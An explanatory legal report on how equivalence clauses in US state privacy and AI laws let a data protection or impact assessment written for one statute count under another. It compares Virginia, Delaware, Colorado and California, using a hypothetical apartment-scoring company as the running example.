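# When One Assessment Counts Under Both AI and Privacy Laws in US States

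## The two kinds of assessment and where they meet

Many US states require companies to write down the risks of certain technologies before using them. Most of these duties come from general privacy acts, which set rules for how companies in nearly every industry collect and use personal data. Others come from laws on artificial intelligence, or from provisions on automated decisions added to privacy acts. A single system can fall under several of these laws. For example, software that decides who gets an apartment uses personal data and automatically makes a serious decision about people. A company that has assessed such software under one law needs to know whether that assessment counts under another or whether it must start again.

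Legislators have often responded with an equivalence clause, which lets an assessment that a company wrote for one law count under another. These clauses are short, and most depend on whether the two documents are similar enough, so this section describes the documents first.

### Assessing a use of data

A data protection assessment is a written comparison of the benefits of a particular use of personal data and the risks to the people concerned. Virginia's 2021 act is the usual template. The Code of Virginia's section *Data protection assessments* places the duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data is used. The controller must write an assessment for targeted advertising, the sale of personal data, any processing of sensitive data, some kinds of profiling, and anything else that presents "a heightened risk of harm to consumers".

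Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Virginia requires an assessment for profiling only when it poses a reasonably foreseeable risk of substantial injury. The statute's examples include financial and reputational injury, offensive intrusions on privacy, and "unlawful disparate impact", which is illegal harm that falls more heavily on one group than on others, intended or not.

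The controller must weigh the benefits to itself, the consumer, other stakeholders and the public against the risks to the consumer's rights, after allowing for safeguards that would reduce those risks. It must also consider the use of de-identified data, what consumers would reasonably expect, the context of the processing, and its relationship with the people whose data it holds. Virginia's section does not expressly forbid processing whose risks outweigh its benefits. California calls its version a risk assessment, and its rules give the goal of "restricting or prohibiting" such processing, as quoted in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025).

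The number of states that require one of these documents varies slightly depending on whether Florida is counted. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, a press release from a technology trade association, put the number of states with general privacy acts at 23 in November. The law blog Byte Back (2026) counted 24 because it included Florida. *The State of Privacy* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, leaves Florida out because the state's law applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, so 23 is the more useful figure for most businesses.

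Cooney, Holmes and Edmonds (2026), in *US state privacy laws require privacy assessments*, found that 17 of the 19 general privacy acts in force in February required assessments. Iowa and Utah are missing from their list. Four more states passed acts during 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), the acts in Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont require assessments, while Alabama's does not. That brings the total to 20 of 23, though the four new acts take effect only between January 2027 and January 2028.

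### Assessing a system

An impact assessment examines an automated system. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system, not the developer that built it) reviews what the system is for, how well it performs and whom it might harm, with discrimination as the main concern. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required these assessments, but the legislature repealed the law before it took effect. Connecticut added a requirement for them to its privacy act in 2025.

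Delaware is the latest state to follow. Its governor signed HB 380 in September 2026, and from 1 January 2027 the state's privacy act will contain both kinds of duty. The existing data protection assessment stays, with changes. *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, from the research group Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), explains that the act will also require impact assessments for profiling, which controllers must repeat "on a regular basis". *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the trigger as profiling that feeds automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a consumer. Under the act, those are decisions to provide or deny such things as housing, loans, insurance, jobs and health care.

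Baker Donelson's *The Delaware Effect* lists what goes into the new document: the purpose and intended uses, a risk analysis, the categories of input and output data, performance metrics, transparency measures, and procedures for monitoring the system after launch. McDermott's *Delaware joins the “fun,” amends state consumer privacy law*, written while the bill was pending, adds a description of safeguards.

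The two assessments share much of their content. Both require a company to establish what the processing is for, what personal data it uses, what harm to people the company can foresee, and what it is doing to prevent that harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to the bill because of this overlap. Its *Comments on Delaware Privacy Letter HB380* called the required analysis of whether profiling poses a heightened risk of harm "duplicative" of the assessment already in Delaware law.

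The Chamber has a point on that item, because a company that has assessed the same profiling for privacy purposes has already had to consider foreseeable harm. The objection is much weaker for performance metrics and monitoring, because neither Delaware's existing section, in FindLaw's copy from January 2026, nor Virginia's mentions them. A controller could complete an adequate data protection assessment of a scoring program without measuring whether the scores are accurate.

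The Virginia and Delaware texts only partly address discrimination. Both list disparate impact among the reasons profiling needs an assessment, so a controller can hardly leave it out of the risks. But neither prescribes a method for finding it. One company might compare rejection rates across racial groups, while another might write a paragraph acknowledging that the risk exists.

### What an equivalence clause does

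Under Virginia's clause, data protection assessments that a controller conducted to comply with other laws or regulations "may comply under this section" if they have "a reasonably comparable scope and effect". Delaware's clause, in the version FindLaw reproduces, is firmer because the other assessment "shall be deemed to satisfy" the state's requirements if it is "reasonably similar in scope and effect" to the one the controller would otherwise have conducted.

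Virginia's clause does not limit the earlier assessment by state or subject, so it could have been done under another state's privacy act, a European regulation or an AI law. Delaware's refers to "another applicable law or regulation", which seems to rule out a law that does not bind the company. Under either wording, a company that wrote its assessment voluntarily, to follow an industry standard, would have trouble relying on the clause. Virginia's legislature can decide what Virginia will accept but cannot make another state accept a Virginia assessment, so a company always has to look for the clause in the law it has yet to satisfy.

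Both clauses refer to a "data protection assessment" that the controller conducted for another law. It is unclear whether an impact assessment conducted under an AI law qualifies. The label probably matters less than the content because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, state privacy acts use several names for the same exercise. Still, a regulator could read the phrase narrowly and accept only documents that weigh the benefits and risks of using personal data.

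The last element is how similar the assessments must be in "scope" and "effect", which neither section defines. A sensible reading is that scope means the activities, data and risks that the document covers, and effect means whether it serves the same purpose. An impact assessment that reports error rates but does not weigh benefits against risks to consumers would then fall short in Virginia, as would a privacy assessment without performance figures under an AI law with a similar clause.

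Nobody certifies the match in advance under either section. In both states, the attorney general can demand and evaluate an assessment relevant to an investigation, so the company makes its own judgement first and may find out much later whether the state agrees.

The two acts also let a single assessment cover "a comparable set of processing operations that include similar activities". This spares a company from writing near-identical assessments under one law, but does not affect whether an assessment also counts under another law.

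Unlike Virginia's law, California's rules have no safe harbour for reasonably similar assessments from other states, as the law firm Bass Berry noted in *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*. A business there may still reuse an existing document once it adds the missing parts.

### Where the duties do not meet

An equivalence clause helps a company only when it can reuse an assessment written for one law to satisfy the other. Often there is nothing to reuse, because only one of the two duties applied to the company. In a simple case, a retailer that sells its customer list must write a data protection assessment in most of the 23 states, but it has no automated system making decisions about people for an impact assessment to examine.

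Hiring is the most important case in the opposite direction. Privacy acts protect "consumers", and nearly all exclude people acting in an employment context. California's is the only one without such an exemption, according to Byte Back, and Morgan Lewis confirms that all four acts of 2026 exclude employment data. The exemptions usually cover job applicants as well as employees. Delaware's, which FPF quotes, covers data about a company's job applicants, employees, agents and independent contractors.

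California's rules, by contrast, require a risk assessment from a business that plans to film job interviews and use emotion-recognition software to decide whom to hire. The example comes from the rules themselves, and Francis and Gluck reproduce it. An employer using the same software outside California may well need no privacy assessment, so if an AI law then requires an impact assessment, the employer has no existing assessment to build on.

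From January 2027, Delaware's employment exemption will no longer cover personal data that companies process in connection with certain profiling "reports". Companies that use résumé-screening tools could then have to provide notice and human review, as Baker Donelson explains. These duties protect any "resident", but the new impact assessment concerns harm to a "consumer", a term that still excludes people in an employment context, so the assessment duty appears not to cover job applicants.

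State privacy acts also leave gaps in lending and health care. Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, notes that every state act exempts data covered by certain federal laws, including the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which governs financial privacy, and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which governs medical records. Some states exempt only the data, while others exempt the whole organisation, so that even a bank's marketing falls outside the act. The four acts of 2026 exempt both the data and the organisations.

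Delaware is moving towards the narrower approach. According to its official summary, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) keeps all GLBA data exempt but limits the exemption for whole organisations to banks, insurers and their affiliates. A lender that scores borrowers on GLBA data would still owe no privacy assessment for the scoring. Laws on automated decisions commonly cover hiring, lending and health care, so the systems most likely to need an impact assessment often have no privacy assessment.

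Whether a company must do a privacy assessment also depends on how many people's data it has. For a company that does not depend on selling data for its income, Oklahoma's act applies from 100,000 residents and Vermont's from 35,000. Delaware's amended act will apply to a company with the data of 10,000 consumers, but it will require assessments only from 50,000 (down from 100,000). A landlord with 20,000 Delaware applicants and tenants would therefore have to follow the act but would not have to do an assessment under it.

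### A rental company's assessment

A hypothetical case avoids most of these gaps and makes it possible to compare the states. Suppose a company rents out apartments across the country and exceeds every state's size threshold. Applicants enter their income, occupation, rental history and household size in an online form. A program turns the answers into a score, and the company rejects the lowest-scoring applicants without human review.

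People looking for a home count as consumers, unlike job applicants, and the company is neither a bank nor a hospital. It uses only the information applicants supply. If it bought credit reports, another exemption might apply, such as the one in Delaware's act for data covered by the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act.

The company already holds a data protection assessment for a Virginia-type act. It needed one because the scoring is profiling, and a wrongly rejected applicant could suffer financial injury or unlawful disparate impact. Following the statute and the usual contents that Cooney and colleagues describe, the document contains:

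- the purpose of the scoring, which is to predict who will pay the rent on time;
- the data on the form, and how the company collects, uses, stores and shares it;
- the benefits: fewer unpaid rents for the company, quicker answers for applicants, and whatever the company can credibly claim for other stakeholders and the public;
- the risks to applicants, including rejection because of a mistake on the form, disparate impact and a data breach;
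- the safeguards, such as encryption, limits on staff access and early deletion of rejected applications;
- notes on whether de-identified data would do, what applicants would reasonably expect, and the context in which a landlord deals with someone who needs a home;
- the company's conclusion that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks.

The company wrote only what the Virginia-type act required. Its document has no figures on how often the score is right, no comparison of rejection rates between groups, no explanation of how the program produces a score, and no plan for checking the program once it is in use.

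## Colorado: a clause repealed before it took effect

Colorado has written two equivalence clauses. The first, in the rules under its 2021 privacy act, lets companies reuse privacy assessments from elsewhere. The second was in the state's repealed 2024 AI law. No court or regulator applied it, so its text is the only evidence of which assessments would have qualified. The most useful comparison is with Colorado's own privacy assessment, because a company that scored consumers in the state would normally have already done one.

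### The privacy assessment for profiling

Under section 6-1-1309 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, a controller may not start processing that presents a heightened risk of harm to consumers until it has written a data protection assessment. The triggers and the weighing of benefits against risks are close to Virginia's. The main difference is that Colorado's attorney general has also written detailed rules on what the assessment must contain.

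Rule 8.04 in the Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* lists 13 items for the assessment, a few of which apply only in particular cases. Most spell out what the statute already implies, such as the data, the purpose, the risks and the safeguards. Others make the assessment harder to treat as a formality by requiring the controller to record who contributed, describe any audit, and have the people responsible sign the document. The controller must also explain how the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. The statute forbids the processing without an assessment, so a controller that cannot honestly give this explanation seems unable to go ahead.

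For profiling that poses a foreseeable risk of harms such as financial injury or unlawful disparate impact, Rule 9.06(F) adds twelve more items, where they are relevant to the risk. Several go well beyond Virginia's act. The controller must:

- explain the training data and logic behind the system, including any statistics in the analysis;
- describe the system's outputs and how it uses them in decisions;
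- give the benefits of automated over manual processing;
- name any software it bought, and include evaluations of that software's accuracy and reliability;
- describe any human involvement;
- report how the system is tested for fairness and disparate impact, with the results.

If the profiling is used in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, the controller must update the assessment at least once a year. Each update must include a new evaluation for fairness and disparate impact.

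The equivalence clause in the Colorado Department of Law's *Section 4 CCR 904-3-8.02* (Rule 8.02) accepts a data protection assessment that a controller conducted to comply with "another jurisdiction's law or regulation" if it is "reasonably similar in scope and effect" to Colorado's own. If the assessment falls short, the controller may submit it with a supplement containing whatever else Colorado requires, an approach California later borrowed. Rule 9.06(G) offers the same two options for profiling, provided that the earlier assessment covered the relevant profiling.

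The Colorado Department of Law included the clause to promote "interoperability" by letting controllers reuse assessments from "other privacy regimes", according to its *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*, which accompanied the draft rules of October 2022. *Colorado Attorney General’s Office Finalizes Latest Colorado Privacy Act Rulemaking* (Stauss and Dolen, 2025) reported final amendments to the rules in October 2025, so a company should check the current text before relying on either clause.

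The rental company from the previous section could use the supplement route. Its Virginia-type assessment, which comes from another jurisdiction, covers the scoring of applicants but does not evaluate fairness or explain how the program works, so it would probably not be similar enough on its own. It would satisfy Colorado's privacy rules if the company added those parts and the other missing profiling items.

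### What the AI law required

Colorado's 2024 law was the first comprehensive state AI statute. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one, such as a decision on jobs, schooling, loans, insurance, health care or housing. Deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which the bill defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, age or disability.

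One of their duties was to complete an impact assessment with seven required items. The table compares these items with Colorado's privacy assessment for profiling and with the document the rental company wrote for a Virginia-type act.

| SB 24-205 item | Colorado privacy assessment for profiling | Rental company's Virginia-type document |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended uses, context and benefits | Yes | Yes |
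| Risks of algorithmic discrimination, and steps to reduce them | Yes, with the results of fairness evaluations | Names the risk but has no comparison of groups |
| Categories of input data, and the outputs | Yes, for personal data | Inputs yes, outputs only in passing |
| Data the deployer used to customise the system | Mostly, through the explanation of training data | No |
| Performance metrics and known limitations | Accuracy and reliability, for purchased software | No |
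| Transparency measures | Partly | No |
| Monitoring after launch, and user safeguards | Partly | No |

The Colorado documents are most similar on discrimination. The privacy rules are more demanding in one respect, because they call for the results of fairness evaluations, while SB 24-205 required an analysis of the risk of discrimination and of the steps taken to reduce it.

Performance is the clearest gap. Rule 9.06(F) covers accuracy only where the controller bought the software, so a landlord that built its own scoring program could complete the privacy assessment without saying how often the score is right. SB 24-205 required the assessment to include "any metrics used" to evaluate the system, but only as far as the deployer reasonably knew or had access to them. A deployer that had never measured performance might have had nothing to report, although it would then have struggled to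 show reasonable care.

A Colorado privacy assessment must cover the measures a controller takes to meet its statutory duties, including the duty to publish a privacy notice. That notice must explain the logic of the profiling in plain language and disclose whether anyone has evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias. A thorough assessment would therefore include much of what SB 24-205 required on transparency. The privacy rules also require controllers to monitor for harm and adjust their safeguards, but neither list of required assessment contents includes a description of how they do so.

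A company that followed the privacy rules' assessment schedule would usually have been early for the AI law. SB 24-205 required a new impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days after an intentional and substantial modification became available, meaning a deliberate change that created a new foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. The privacy rules treat a change that materially alters the level of risk as a new processing activity, which the controller must assess before it begins.

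After a substantial modification, the deployer also had to state how closely its use of the system had matched the developer's intended uses, an item with no counterpart in the privacy rules.

### Would the privacy assessment have counted?

Under section 6-1-1703(3)(e) of the AI law, an impact assessment that a deployer completed to comply with "another applicable law or regulation" would have met Colorado's requirements if it was "reasonably similar in scope and effect" to the one Colorado otherwise required. The Colorado Privacy Act was another applicable law for any company it bound. But the privacy act requires a "data protection assessment", while the clause referred to an "impact assessment".

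A strict reader could argue that the difference in terms was deliberate. The Colorado General Assembly had already used "data protection assessment" in its privacy act, and it cited that act elsewhere in the AI bill, on the right to opt out of profiling. It could have named data protection assessments in the clause if it had wanted them to count.

The broader reading is more convincing. The bill did not define "impact assessment" and used the term loosely. It required developers to give deployers information through materials "such as model cards, dataset cards, or other impact assessments". A model card is a short description of what an AI model is for and how well it performs. If that was a kind of impact assessment, it is hard to see why a much longer document on the risks of profiling would not be. The strict reading would also have oddly favored European documents over Colorado's own,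 because European privacy law calls its version a data protection *impact* assessment.

It is also unclear how similar an assessment had to be. The bill set tougher tests elsewhere. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could avoid the assessment if, among other conditions, they gave consumers any developer's assessment with information "substantially similar" to the seven items. Banks could comply through their regulators' rules, but only if those rules were "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" the AI law. The clause used the weaker phrase "reasonably similar" and compared scope and effect, not individual pieces of information. This suggests that an otherwise thorough assessment could have qualified even if one item was thin or missing.

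On that reading, the rental company's Virginia-type document would have failed because it covered the purpose and the input data but had little or nothing on most of the other items. The same document with its Colorado privacy supplement would have had a good chance of passing, especially if the company had bought its scoring program and so had to include accuracy evaluations. It would still have been weak on monitoring, which the company could have fixed by adding a page or two.

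SB 24-205 did not offer the supplement route. If the earlier document was not similar enough, the deployer would have had to complete Colorado's own impact assessment. It could presumably have reused most of the text, so the extra work might have been small. The legal risk was a bigger concern, because a company could have relied on the clause in good faith and been wrong about whether its document was similar enough.

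As in Virginia, the company would have judged first whether its assessment was similar enough to count. The attorney general could then have demanded the assessment, giving the company up to 90 days to produce it, and evaluated whether it complied. The attorney general also had the sole power to enforce the law and could have written rules on the content of impact assessments, so in practice that office would have decided what was similar unless a court disagreed. The law presumed that deployers had used reasonable care if they complied with the whole section on their duties. A company whose assessment was rejected would have lost that presumption, in addition to having to write another assessment.

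The legislature probably meant the clause to cover only the duty to complete an assessment, because it introduced the clause as an exception to that duty. Read literally, however, the clause covered more, because an accepted document satisfied "the requirements established in this subsection". The same subsection also required deployers to keep records and to check every year that each system was not causing discrimination.

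Colorado's privacy rules may also not have recognized an impact assessment done for the state's own AI law, because they accept only assessments made for another *jurisdiction's* law. The AI law's clause was broader and covered work done for any other applicable law, including the state's privacy act. A company that started with the impact assessment could have reused its text in a privacy assessment, but no clause made the first document count as the second. This looks like an accident of timing, since the privacy rules took effect in July 2023, before the AI law existed.

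### The repeal

When Polis signed the AI law, he warned of a "complex compliance regime", and he soon set up a working group to revise it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law was originally due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June, the date given in Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

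Meanwhile, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. The attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement, and a federal court made that agreement binding. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the order was to last until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's next request for an injunction, and also covered any replacement law passed in that legislative session.

Governor Polis signed the 2024 law's replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. It drops impact assessments and, with them, the equivalence clause. Most of the new act, apparently including the repeal, takes effect only on 1 January 2027, six months after the old law's start date, so the old law appears to be in force on paper for those six months. This seems to have had little practical effect, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the 2024 law as "never implemented".

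The new act covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which it defines as technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. Its duties apply when the output materially influences a consequential decision. Decisions about residential leases count as consequential, so the rental company will have to tell applicants that it uses the program. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it will have to give them a description of the decision and the program's part in it. The applicant can then ask to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision.

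The legislature kept the idea of equivalence but now applies it to notices. Schools can use the processes they already have under federal student privacy law. A lender can send one notice instead of two, but only if the notice that federal credit law requires "also satisfies" Colorado's requirements.

The rental company still has to write a privacy assessment, because the new act leaves section 6-1-1309 in place. The company must explain the program's logic, evaluate its scoring for disparate impact and update the assessment each year. For this company, the repeal mainly removes the items on performance, transparency and monitoring that the privacy rules do not fully cover.

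The change is much larger for hiring. SB 24-205 protected every Colorado resident, so an employer with a high-risk résumé-screening system would have had to assess it. The privacy act, like most others, generally leaves out job applicants. The new act will entitle applicants to notices and human review, but neither law will require an employer to assess the system in advance.

Virginia's legislature had approved a similar AI bill, HB 2094, which would also have required impact assessments for high-risk systems, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. The requirement remains in the Connecticut and Delaware privacy acts.

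### The attorney general's new rules

SB 26-189 requires the attorney general to adopt rules on notices, correction and human review by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* shows that the office filed a first draft on 11 August 2026 and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October. It issued a revised draft on 6 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the hearing complained of possible conflicts with existing laws and too little time to comply.

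One of those conflicts could involve the privacy act. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that SB 26-189 does not explain how its duties fit with the privacy rules on profiling, which already require notices and opt-outs for many of the same decisions. They hope the attorney general will clarify this, and suggest that companies build on their privacy programmes in the meantime. The rental company could do so, because its privacy assessment already describes the data, the outputs and the role of the score, which is much of what it needs to explain a rejection.

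The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to a draft rule that would make deployers name each source of personal data, including individual data brokers (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Chamber wants deployers to give categories of sources instead, which it says would be consistent with the privacy act.

Another change the Chamber wants would make the revised draft less consistent with the existing privacy rules. The draft treats a system's final scores and rankings as personal data that people can obtain on request. The Chamber wants to limit disclosure to the categories of data behind them, but the privacy rules already entitle consumers to "final Profiling decisions" and inferences about them.

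EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, wanted stronger rules. It filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay, and welcomed the draft as a positive step. But its counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many provisions "will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". The attorney general may make rules to implement and clarify the act, but the act contains no duty to conduct impact assessments, so restoring one would probably take new legislation.

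## California: reuse the document and add what is missing

California completed privacy rules with a different kind of equivalence clause in the year before Colorado repealed its AI law. A business can start from almost any assessment it already has, but it must add anything California requires that the document lacks. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which has called itself CalPrivacy since September 2025, wrote the rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). Its board adopted them in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026.

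### When a business needs a risk assessment

Section 7150(b) of the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* lists six activities that require a risk assessment:

- selling personal information, or sharing it for targeted advertising;
- processing sensitive personal information, except for routine staff matters such as payroll;
- using automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for a significant decision about a consumer;
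- inferring traits such as ability, health or reliability from systematic observation of job applicants, workers or students;
- inferring such traits from a person's presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic or a place of worship;
- processing personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions, or to train facial recognition, emotion recognition and similar technology.

A significant decision is one that provides or denies housing, lending or other financial services, education, work or health care. California's definition of ADMT covers only technology that replaces human decision-making or whose output a business uses without human involvement. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's 2026 law is broader and also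 covers technology that merely assists a person.

The rental company needs a California risk assessment because its program rejects the lowest-scoring applicants and nobody reviews the result. That is the only reason, since nothing on its form counts as sensitive. If the company had a trained employee review every low score, with the power to overrule it, California would not require the assessment. A Virginia-type act probably still would, because profiling can require an assessment under such an act even if a person makes the final decision.

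The law firm Littler suggests that employers consider this kind of change, and notes that the requirement does not cover automated employment decisions that receive substantial human review. An employer would still have to check whether other triggers apply, such as systematic observation of staff.

*FSOR Appendix B*, in which the CPPA replies to comments on its May 2025 revision, records objections that companies could escape the rules with minimal human involvement and that people tend to defer to automated systems. The agency answered that a reviewer must actually analyze the output, which includes spending the necessary time on it. That is a reasonable reading of the definition, but an outsider would struggle to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves every score.

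### What the assessment must contain

The business must determine whether the risks to consumers' privacy outweigh the benefits of the processing. Section 7152 requires it to identify:

1. the specific purpose of the processing;
2. the categories of personal information, including sensitive information, and the minimum the purpose requires;
3. operational details, such as sources, retention periods, the number of consumers, recipients and, for ADMT, the system's logic and output;
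4. the benefits;
5. the negative impacts on consumers' privacy, with their sources and causes;
6. the safeguards;
7. whether the business will go ahead;
8. the people who provided information for the assessment;
9. the date of approval and the people who reviewed or approved the assessment, including someone with a say in whether the processing goes ahead.

The business must work through all nine items, but the written report the agency can demand does not have to include the benefits or negative impacts. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* says the agency dropped those two from the report to simplify implementation. One commenter objected that this undermines the purpose of the exercise. The CPPA replied that businesses must still identify benefits and risks, and that it can take action against those that do not.

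A California report is also harder to use in other states because it doesn't have to include benefits or risks, which are the core of a Virginia or Colorado assessment. A company that operates in several states would do better to write the other state's assessment first and then add California's items.

### Section 7156(b) and Business F

Section 7156(b) lets a business meet the requirements of section 7152 with a risk assessment that it "prepared for another purpose". That assessment must contain all the required information or be "paired with the outstanding information".

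The phrase "another purpose" is broader than Delaware's "another applicable law or regulation", so a company could use an assessment it wrote voluntarily or for an AI law. The document's name should not matter much, because the agency's example involves a "data protection assessment".

In that example, Business F plans to sell personal information and already has an assessment that complies with another state's privacy law. That law covers most of section 7152 but does not explicitly require everything. Business F must add:

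- whatever its document lacks on the categories of data and the minimum it needs;
- any missing operational details, which for a sale might include retention periods, the approximate number of consumers, or what the business tells them;
- a statement of whether it will go ahead with the sale;
- the name and position of the person with authority to take part in that decision.

The example does not specify which data and operational details are missing, so a real company has to compare its own document with the list.

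Under California's checklist, a company must add any missing item, even if the rest of the document is excellent. The clause in Colorado's 2024 AI law set a test of overall similarity instead, so an otherwise thorough assessment might have counted despite a missing item, but a company could not have been sure of that in advance. With the checklist, a company can check its work line by line and start from any document, however thin. Quality is still open to some argument, because the rules reject generic purposes such as "to improve our services".

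### What the rental company must add

The rental company can use its Virginia-type assessment as follows.

| Section 7152 item | Already in the document | What the company must add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Predicting who will pay the rent on time | Nothing |
| 2. Data | The information on the form | The minimum it needs to predict payment |
| 3. Collection, use and sources | Yes | Nothing |
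| 3. Retention | Early deletion of rejected applications | A period for each category of data, or the criteria for setting one |
| 3. Contact with applicants | The online form and its context | Little or nothing |
| 3. Number of applicants | No | An approximate figure |
| 3. Disclosures to applicants | No | What it tells them about the processing, and how |
| 3. Recipients | A general account of sharing | Names or categories, and why each receives the data |
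| 3. Logic and output | No | How the program produces a score, its assumptions and limitations, and how the score leads to a rejection |
| 4. Benefits | Yes | Nothing |
| 5. Negative impacts | Mistaken rejection, disparate impact, data breach | The sources and causes, where missing |
| 6. Safeguards | Yes | Nothing |
| 7. Decision to proceed | Only the conclusion that benefits outweigh risks | A statement that it will use the program |
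| 8. Contributors | No | Their names, leaving out lawyers who gave legal advice |
| 9. Approval | No | The date, and the names and positions of reviewers and approvers |

Most of the additions are facts the company already knows or can easily find out. Stating the minimum data the program needs could be more awkward. If the program predicts payment just as well without household size, the company will have trouble explaining why it asks for that information.

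The company may also find it difficult to explain the program's logic if it bought the software. Under section 7153, a business that supplies ADMT for significant decisions must give its customer all the facts it has that the customer needs for its own risk assessment, but only if the supplier trained the technology on personal information. Besides adding text, the company must get the assessment reviewed and approved by someone who can take part in the decision to use the program.

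Section 7152 does not require figures on how often the score is right or a comparison of rejection rates between groups. The company has to state the limitations of the program's logic, which might lead it to discuss accuracy, and the rules suggest policies to prevent unlawful discrimination as one possible safeguard. But the company could complete California's assessment without testing the program. The document would then lack the fairness evaluations that Colorado's privacy rules require.

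### How the AI provisions disappeared

California's list was once closer to an AI impact assessment. The CPPA circulated drafts for its board to discuss, including *Risk Assessment Regulations* (2023), before it began the formal process in November 2024. The final rules do not use the term "artificial intelligence", which the CPPA's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024) defined as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

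The November text also defined ADMT more broadly, covering technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" a human decision, for example by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. Under that version, the rental company could not have avoided an assessment by adding a reviewer who relied mainly on the score.

In May 2025 the agency removed much of this material. According to the CPPA, the revision:

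- deleted the definition of artificial intelligence;
- limited ADMT to uses without human involvement;
- removed the requirement to identify certain evaluations of ADMT, together with related policies, procedures and training;
- removed the requirement to address the quality of the personal information;
- dropped insurance and criminal justice from the list of significant decisions;
- removed deepfakes and the operation of generative models from the training trigger.

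The agency said it made most of these changes to simplify implementation for businesses "at this time". It also said it might revisit the definitions of ADMT and significant decisions in later rules.

The same revision reworked section 7156(b) and added the example of Business F. The agency wanted to let businesses build on existing work and to reduce the burden on those operating in several states. It also wanted a clear standard to stop businesses from relying on assessments "not as thorough or privacy-protective" as California's. It based the example on Colorado's privacy rules, which it says "overlap significantly" with section 7152.

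These changes made reuse easier because the clause now shows businesses how to supplement a document, and the list contains fewer items that an ordinary privacy assessment would lack. The rental company would also have had to address the evaluations of ADMT if they had stayed on the list.

### Objections from business and consumer groups

Business groups had argued that the agency was exceeding its powers. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, wrote in February that voters had limited the agency to protecting consumer privacy when they approved Proposition 24 in 2020. It argued that this mission "does not extend to broader AI regulation" and compared the draft with the European Union's AI Act and Colorado's AI law.

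The CPPA answered similar criticism after the May revision. It said the CCPA requires the agency to write rules on access and opt-out rights for ADMT, "including profiling". It also said the rules protect privacy whatever the technology, so they still apply when AI processes personal information. One commenter had worried that companies would now call their algorithms "AI" to claim an exemption, but the agency rejected the idea that the label would exempt them, for the same reason.

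CalChamber's argument is weak against the rules on automated decisions, because the statute mentions such decisions. It was stronger against the proposed triggers for deepfakes and generative models, which have no explicit basis in the provision the agency cited. The agency never conceded the point, but the May revision removed the provisions most vulnerable to the argument.

Other comments concerned duplicated work. The Future of Privacy Forum (2025) asked for rules compatible with those of other leading states where practical. One later commenter called California's assessment duplicative, and another wanted the CPPA to require an assessment only when processing is likely to result in a high risk to people, as European law does. The CPPA said its rules were already consistent with other frameworks where possible and let businesses use existing work to meet section 7152.

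The CPPA would not accept outside work without checking it against its own requirements. This is clearest in the cybersecurity audit rules from the same package. Commenters asked the agency to list security frameworks and treat businesses that use them as compliant, but it refused because using a framework does not necessarily mean that a business has done a thorough and independent audit. Instead, it let businesses reuse an earlier audit if they add what is missing, as they can with risk assessments.

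Consumer advocates thought the agency had given up too much. Davisson (2025), testifying for EPIC in July, said it had "hollowed out" the risk assessment duties. Other critics wanted the agency to restore the November version, which would have required businesses to submit abridged assessments every year. They also wanted the agency to make those assessments public. The agency declined, noting that it can still demand full reports.

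Another commenter dismissed complaints about the burden, arguing that most businesses already do such assessments elsewhere, and the agency agreed. This argument is persuasive for a company like Business F but less so for employers, which often have no earlier assessment to reuse.

### Why lawyers give different answers

Law firms seem to disagree about whether an existing assessment is enough. Kegler Brown says a business does not need a separate risk assessment for each law, because the rules expressly permit reuse. JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* answers "Probably not" to whether a business can just rely on its assessments for other states.

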